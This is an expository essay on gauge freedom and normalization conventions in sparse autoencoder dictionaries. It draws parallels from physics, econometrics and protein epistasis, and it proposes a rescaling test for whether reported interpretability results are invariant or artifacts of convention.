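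### Are the descriptions equivalent?

To call two descriptions equivalent, we have to say what both must preserve. Requiring only that both solve a theory's equations makes far too much equivalent. *On Surplus Structure Arguments* (Fletcher, 2021) presents Gordon Belot's challenge to this common standard, which counts any transformation that turns solutions into solutions as a symmetry, and solutions related by a symmetry as physically equivalent. For example, a ball dropped from a tower and a ball thrown from it both obey Newton's laws. Swapping these two solutions and leaving all others alone turns solutions into solutions, so the standard treats the two as equivalent, even though the balls land in different places.

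A definition of equivalence for dictionaries can be too broad in the same way. If two dictionaries were equivalent whenever their training loss was equal, runs from different random starts could count as equivalent even when they shared few atoms. The directions of the atoms would then be a convention too, and by this argument almost everything about a dictionary would be an artifact.

The economics paper *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which two sets of unknowns are equivalent only if a transformation between them preserves the model's equations and all of its assumptions, not just the data it predicts. In one of its examples, two people form a link if their sociabilities plus their similarity exceed a random shock. Subtracting person 1's sociability from everyone's, and twice that amount from every shock,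 leaves all the links the same. But the model also assumes that people's sociabilities are independent random draws. The subtraction breaks this assumption because it makes person 1's sociability always zero and everyone else's depend on person 1's original value.

By this standard, a sparse autoencoder's activation function and training loss are part of the model. Rescaling a latent gives an equivalent description if the penalty weights each activation by the length of its atom, but not if the penalty only adds up the activations. The same scale-dependent result can therefore be an artifact in one autoencoder and not in another.

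Two descriptions can also be equivalent for an isolated system but not once it interacts with another. Rovelli (2013), in *Why Gauge?*, imagines a fleet of spaceships in otherwise empty space that can measure only the distances between them. Moving the whole fleet changes no distance, so the position of a single ship is pure gauge. Suppose a second fleet arrives and all the ships are in a line, three in one fleet and two in the other. The first fleet has two independent distances and the second has one, but the five ships together have four. The extra one is the distance between the fleets, which depends on the position of a ship in each. Rovelli concludes that gauge variables are "handles" through which systems couple, and that we can measure such a variable even though the system's own equations don't predict it.

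Rovelli (2020), in *Gauge Is More Than Mathematical Redundancy*, adds that splitting a system in two has the reverse effect, since the invariants of the parts contain less information than those of the whole. Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, also defend surplus structure, arguing that any theory needs it to represent a rich collection of local fields.

Crosscoders are a similar case. The ratio between the lengths of two atoms is arbitrary if the atoms belong to separate autoencoders, but invariant if they belong to the same crosscoder latent. Discarding atom lengths as surplus, as one might with separate autoencoders, would remove the information that a crosscoder is used to compare.

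People who agree that two descriptions are equivalent can still disagree about what to do with them. Dewar (2016), in *Sophistication about symmetries*, distinguishes two ways of dealing with surplus structure. The usual way is to reduce the theory to its invariants. For a ReLU dictionary, that would mean discarding atoms and activations and keeping an unordered set of contributions, each a function from inputs to vectors. Dewar's alternative is a "sophisticated" theory, which keeps all the descriptions but treats a symmetry as relating two copies of the same structure. We would keep using atoms and activations but regard rescaled dictionaries as the same dictionary. Bradley and Weatherall (2025), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, reply that there is no physically or philosophically important difference between the two. For someone reading a dictionary, the choice is mostly practical,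 because both approaches rule out the same conclusions, such as that a latent's activation is 2 regardless of how the dictionary is normalized.

### Results after gauge fixing are invariant

Even when two descriptions are equivalent, the artifact argument works only if the result differs between them, which depends on how we state the result. For example, "Latent 1 has an activation of 10" is true in only one description, but adding "when its atom has length one" makes it true in both.

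Wallace gives a short general proof. Let f be a gauge fixing, a rule that takes any dictionary D to one chosen equivalent of it. By definition, f(D) is equivalent to D, and if D and D′ are equivalent, then f(D) = f(D′). Now let q be any quantity at all, such as the activation of latent 1 on some input. If D and D′ are equivalent, then

q(f(D)) = q(f(D′))

because the two sides apply q to the same dictionary. A quantity that we compute after fixing the gauge is therefore invariant, even if q itself is not. Fixing the gauge doesn't lose information either. If f(D) = f(D′), then D and D′ are both equivalent to the same dictionary and so to each other.

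Different conventions produce different invariants. Suppose that in the original description, latent 1's largest activation on the data is 4 and its activation on (10, 11) is 2.

| Convention | Activation on (10, 11) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Atom of length one | 10 | Length of the contribution |
| Encoder row of length one | 1.41 | Distance from the input to the line where the latent switches on |
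| Largest activation of one | 0.5 | Activation relative to the latent's own maximum |

All three numbers are the same whichever equivalent description we start from, so a difference between them doesn't make any of them an artifact. They measure different things, and which one to use depends on our question. The first measures the size of a latent's effect on the reconstruction, and the second measures how far an input is from switching the latent off.

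Proving that a result is invariant doesn't make it interesting. If we scale every atom to length one and sort the latents by the third coordinate of their atoms, each latent's position in the list is invariant under rescaling and reordering, but that position is of no interest.

Gao proves that if a quantity varies among equivalent descriptions, no data can determine it in general, and adding a normalization doesn't change that. This seems to contradict Wallace's result, but Gao's theorem is about q, while Wallace's is about q(f(D)), which Gao describes as a different quantity. A researcher who computes the activation at unit length makes a mistake by reporting it as the activation without mentioning the length.

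Wallace thinks the real problem with most gauge fixings is that they aren't local. In Coulomb gauge, a common choice in electromagnetism, the potential at a point is invariant, but it depends on the magnetic field everywhere in space, so it describes more than that point.

Conventions for dictionaries differ in the same way. Scaling an atom to length one depends only on that atom. Scaling a latent so that its largest activation is one depends on the whole dataset, so a single new text can change the latent's value on every other text. If a new text raised latent 1's largest activation from 4 to 8, the latent's value on (10, 11) would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, although neither the latent nor that input had changed. A latent's rank also depends on all the other latents.

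### Which statements survive a change of scale?

Psychologists had the same problem with scales of loudness and intelligence. In 1946, S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers leave them equally good. We can multiply lengths by any positive number, as when converting meters to feet. For everyday temperatures, we can also move the zero, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If a scale only ranks things, we can make any change that preserves the ranking. The philosopher Patrick Suppes later stated the rule that a numerical statement is meaningful only if the changes allowed for its scale preserve its truth or falsity.

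Gao's example of a warmer day shows what the rule excludes. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins. The percentage depends on the scale's zero point, so "the temperature rose by 1,000%" isn't meaningful until we name the scale.

In a ReLU autoencoder where rescaling is free, the admissible changes multiply each latent's activations by a positive factor of its own.

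| Statement | Do these changes preserve its truth? |
|---|---|
| Latent 1 is twice as active on this input as on that one | Yes |
| Latent 1 is more strongly correlated than latent 2 with text being in French | Yes |
| Latent 1 is more active than latent 2 on this input | No |
| The average activation of all latents is higher on French text than on English text | No in general |

The statement that a latent is twice as active also requires a fixed zero, which the ReLU provides. It would fail too in independent component analysis, where the mean of each source is a convention. We can repair the statement comparing latents 1 and 2 by adding "when both atoms have length one". Naming the convention gives a definite truth value to a statement that lacked one, so the rule agrees with Wallace's proof.

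Transforming the data can make a result depend on scale again without anyone noticing. Gao discusses a result by Chen and Roth (2024) on log(1 + Y), which economists use when a variable such as income is sometimes zero. If a treatment moves people from zero to a positive income or the reverse, changing the units of income can make the estimated average effect as large or small as one likes.

Sparse activations are especially vulnerable to artifacts of convention because they are zero on most inputs. Suppose a latent has activations of 0 and 9 on two French texts, and 2 and 5 on two English texts. The average of log(1 + z) is 1.15 for French and 1.45 for English. If we divide the activations by 10 and multiply the atom by 10, the averages become 0.32 and 0.29, so French now has the higher average. The ordinary average is higher for French under both scalings.

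### Conventions that don't pick exactly one description

Wallace's proof applies only if the rule leaves exactly one description in each set of equivalent ones. He shows that a well-known convention, unitary gauge, can leave more than one description or none. This convention takes a matter field, which has a size and a phase (an angle) at every point, and sets the phase to zero so that the field is real and positive. In a region where the field vanishes, it has no phase to set, so the rule leaves more than one description. Depending on how the field behaves far away, it may also have an overall phase that no permitted change of gauge can remove. The rule then leaves no description, and imposing it anyway discards information that an outside observer could measure.

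A convention that allows several equivalent dictionaries is incomplete, and results can still depend on which one is used. Requiring unit-length atoms doesn't fix the order of the latents or, in a signed code, their signs. It also doesn't fix the direction of a dead latent's atom, so dead latents can affect measurements of how evenly the atoms cover the space.

A rule is more than a convention if it leaves some cases with no description. For example, requiring nonnegativity in a signed code excludes every source that takes both positive and negative values.

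Whether a rule excludes anything can depend on the rest of the model. Gao cites research on skill development, in which economists have to choose a scale for skill because they can't observe it directly. Choosing a new scale in every period is harmless if the model lets skill in one period depend on earlier skill in a fully flexible way. But some standard formulas already determine the relative scale of different periods, so with them the same choice is an additional assumption and can bias the estimates. Similarly, the unit-norm rule excludes nothing in an autoencoder with the weighted L1 penalty, but it is a restriction in a TopK autoencoder.

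Even a rule that picks exactly one description may have to be discontinuous. Vladimir Gribov found in 1978 that in the kind of gauge theory that describes the nuclear forces, several equivalent fields can satisfy the Coulomb gauge condition. Isadore Singer then proved that, under fairly general conditions, no continuous rule can pick one field from each set of equivalent fields. Sign rules for atoms must also be discontinuous, for a similar but simpler reason.

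Wallace's proof never assumes that the rule is continuous, so jumps don't affect it. They do matter when we have only estimates. Hamilton, Waggoner and Zha (2007) warn in *Normalization in Econometrics* that a poor normalization can produce distributions with several peaks, confidence intervals split into separate pieces, and a very misleading picture of the uncertainty.

One of their examples mixes two bell curves with centers μ₁ and μ₂, where a share p of the data comes from the first. Swapping the names of the curves doesn't change the mixture, so economists have used either p > 0.5 or μ₁ > μ₂ to tell them apart. Suppose the centers are 1 and −1 and each curve supplies about half the data. The estimated share of the curve at 1 might be 0.52 in one sample and 0.48 in the next. With the rule p > 0.5, the estimate of μ₁ then jumps from 1 to −1. Its average over many samples is near 0, although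 neither curve is centered there. With the rule μ₁ > μ₂, the estimate stays near 1.

Hamilton and colleagues propose that the boundary of the permitted values should lie where nearby parameter values give the same distribution of data or where the likelihood is zero. The rule μ₁ > μ₂ has its boundary where the two centers coincide, and there p has no effect on the data. Neither condition holds at p = 0.5, so a boundary there can cut through a set of good estimates. In a simpler example, each observation is σ times standard normal noise, so only the size of σ matters. The rule σ > 0 satisfies the principle because the likelihood is zero at its boundary, σ = 0.

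No sign rule for atoms can fully satisfy this principle. An atom in two or more dimensions can turn continuously from d to −d without ever becoming short, whereas a number must pass through zero to get from 2 to −2. Some part of the boundary must therefore run through atoms that the data determine well. We can at least keep the boundary away from the estimates by taking an atom from one run as a reference and choosing the sign of each matching atom so that its inner product with the reference is positive. The boundary is then 90 degrees from the reference.

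A convention can also distort distances. The unit-length atoms (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1), rounded to two decimals, are about one degree apart. If we instead set the first entry of each atom to one, they become (1, 100) and (1, −100). Gao shows that dividing by one chosen coefficient can even reverse the conclusion about whether a sequence of estimates converges, and that unit length avoids this problem. *The Unit-effect Normalisation in Set-identified Structural Vector Autoregressions* (2022) describes a similar failure in macroeconomics, where scaling a shock to have an effect of one unit can leave its possible effects on other variables unbounded.

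### A dispute about proteins

Biologists who model how a protein's sequence determines its function also have to fix a gauge. *GaugeFixer*, a software library, illustrates this with sequences of a single letter, A or B. The model calculates a sequence's value by adding a constant to a number for its letter. If A has a value of 0 and B has a value of 2, the constant and the numbers for A and B could be 0, 0 and 2, or 1, −1 and 1. In the first version, the number for B is the effect of changing A to B. In the second, the constant is the average value of the two sequences, and the number for B is the difference between B's value and that average.

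Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this freedom in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*. They studied four positions in the protein GB1, each with 20 possible amino acids, using an earlier experiment that measured how well nearly all 160,000 combinations bind to an antibody. Their model has a constant, 80 parameters for single amino acids and 2,400 for pairs.

In the zero-sum gauge, which measures everything from the average sequence, the constant is −4.68 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. The model gives the natural protein a score of −0.21, which is 4.47 higher, or roughly a factor of 20. Single amino acids account for 2.32 of the difference and pairs for 2.15. In a gauge that measures everything from the natural protein, the constant would be −0.21 and the protein's own amino acids would contribute nothing. Interactions therefore account for nearly half of the natural protein's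 score only when it is measured from the average sequence.

Posfai and colleagues also used gauges centered on three groups of sequences that bind well. The full model makes the same predictions in every gauge. But when they deleted the 2,400 pair parameters, the simplified model from each group's own gauge was far more accurate for that group than the one from the zero-sum gauge. The choice of gauge mattered after the deletion because the remaining terms hold different information in each gauge. A researcher who drops all of a dictionary's activations below a fixed cutoff does something similar.

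The same freedom lies behind a disagreement about how often mutations interact (epistasis). Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that most studies overestimated interactions by measuring effects from a single reference sequence. They average over all sequences instead. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, reply that the two approaches describe the same fitted model if both use ordinary least squares.

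Their smallest example has two positions with two variants each. The sequences AB, aB and Ab have a value of 0, and ab has a value of 1.

| | Measured from AB | Measured from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 |
| Effect of position 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Effect of position 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0.25 |

If we measure effects from AB, neither mutation has an effect alone, and the interaction accounts for the whole change. If we measure them from the average, the single positions explain two thirds of the variance among the four sequences and the interaction explains one third. Both sets of coefficients are invariants, since each follows from the four values and a stated convention.

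Dupic and colleagues argue that the choice between them should depend on the biological question. If an antibody evolves by successive mutations from a known ancestor, effects measured relative to that ancestor determine which evolutionary paths are open to it. In a population that constantly reshuffles its genes, average effects are more relevant because each variant appears with many different partners.

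Parts of this dispute go beyond convention. Park and colleagues also tested a method that computes each coefficient from a few individual measurements. Dupic and colleagues agree that this method is very sensitive to noise, though most of the original studies didn't use it. The groups disagree about whether to pass the measurements through a nonlinear function first, and that choice changes the model itself.

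The equivalence also fails if the fit penalizes the coefficients. Excluding the constant, the absolute values of the coefficients in the table add up to 1 when measured from AB and 0.75 when measured from the average. An L1 penalty would therefore be lower for the version measured from the average, while a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients would be lower for the version measured from AB. Posfai and colleagues warn that penalizing squared parameters during fitting fixes the gauge but also changes the model's predictions. An L1 penalty in an autoencoder has both effects too when it determines where an activation's zero is.

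### A test for reported results

We can check any reported result by changing the description and recomputing it. For a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, this means rescaling every latent, including any threshold, by its own random positive factor. We then shuffle the latents, and in a signed code we also flip some signs. Before recomputing the result, we check that every contribution is still the same on a sample of inputs. The outcome falls into one of four classes:

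| Result | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A latent's activation has a correlation of 0.6 with text being in French | It stays at 0.6 | Invariant |
| Latent 1 has an activation of 10 on (10, 11) | It changes, but returns to 10 whenever we set the atom's length to one | Invariant in disguise |
| The average of log(1 + z) is higher for English than for French | The order can reverse | Dependent on an arbitrary choice |
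| A dictionary has two opposite latents for position in the text | It stays the same, but could change if we retrained with signed activations | Dependent on a modeling assumption |

The numbers for latent 1 and for log(1 + z) both change, so we can't tell by recomputing alone whether a number reflects an invariant or an arbitrary choice. We also need a convention under which the number answers our question. Unit length works for latent 1, because the activation becomes the length of its contribution. It also makes the average of log(1 + z) invariant, but it gives no reason to add 1 rather than 0.1 or 10, so that result stays arbitrary unless someone can justify the constant.

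Dependence on a modeling assumption is easy to miss, because the result may not change when we recompute it under a different convention. To detect it, we have to retrain with a different activation function, penalty or mix of data. A result that depends on such an assumption isn't necessarily an artifact. If nonnegativity is right for the features, a dictionary that assumes it may describe them better than one that doesn't, but the result is then only as well supported as that assumption.

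If the latents' contributions to the reconstruction change during the check, the operation wasn't a gauge freedom of that model. This happens in a TopK autoencoder, where rescaling one latent can switch another off. A different result then doesn't show whether the original result depends on a convention, because the reconstruction has changed too.

The random rescaling test also misses changes that affect a model's predictions but that the data barely constrain. Posfai and colleagues call these "sloppy modes" to distinguish them from gauge freedoms. Rotating a group of dense latents among themselves may be such a change, since it can leave the reconstruction nearly as good while giving every latent in the group a new direction. Training from several random starts can reveal this.
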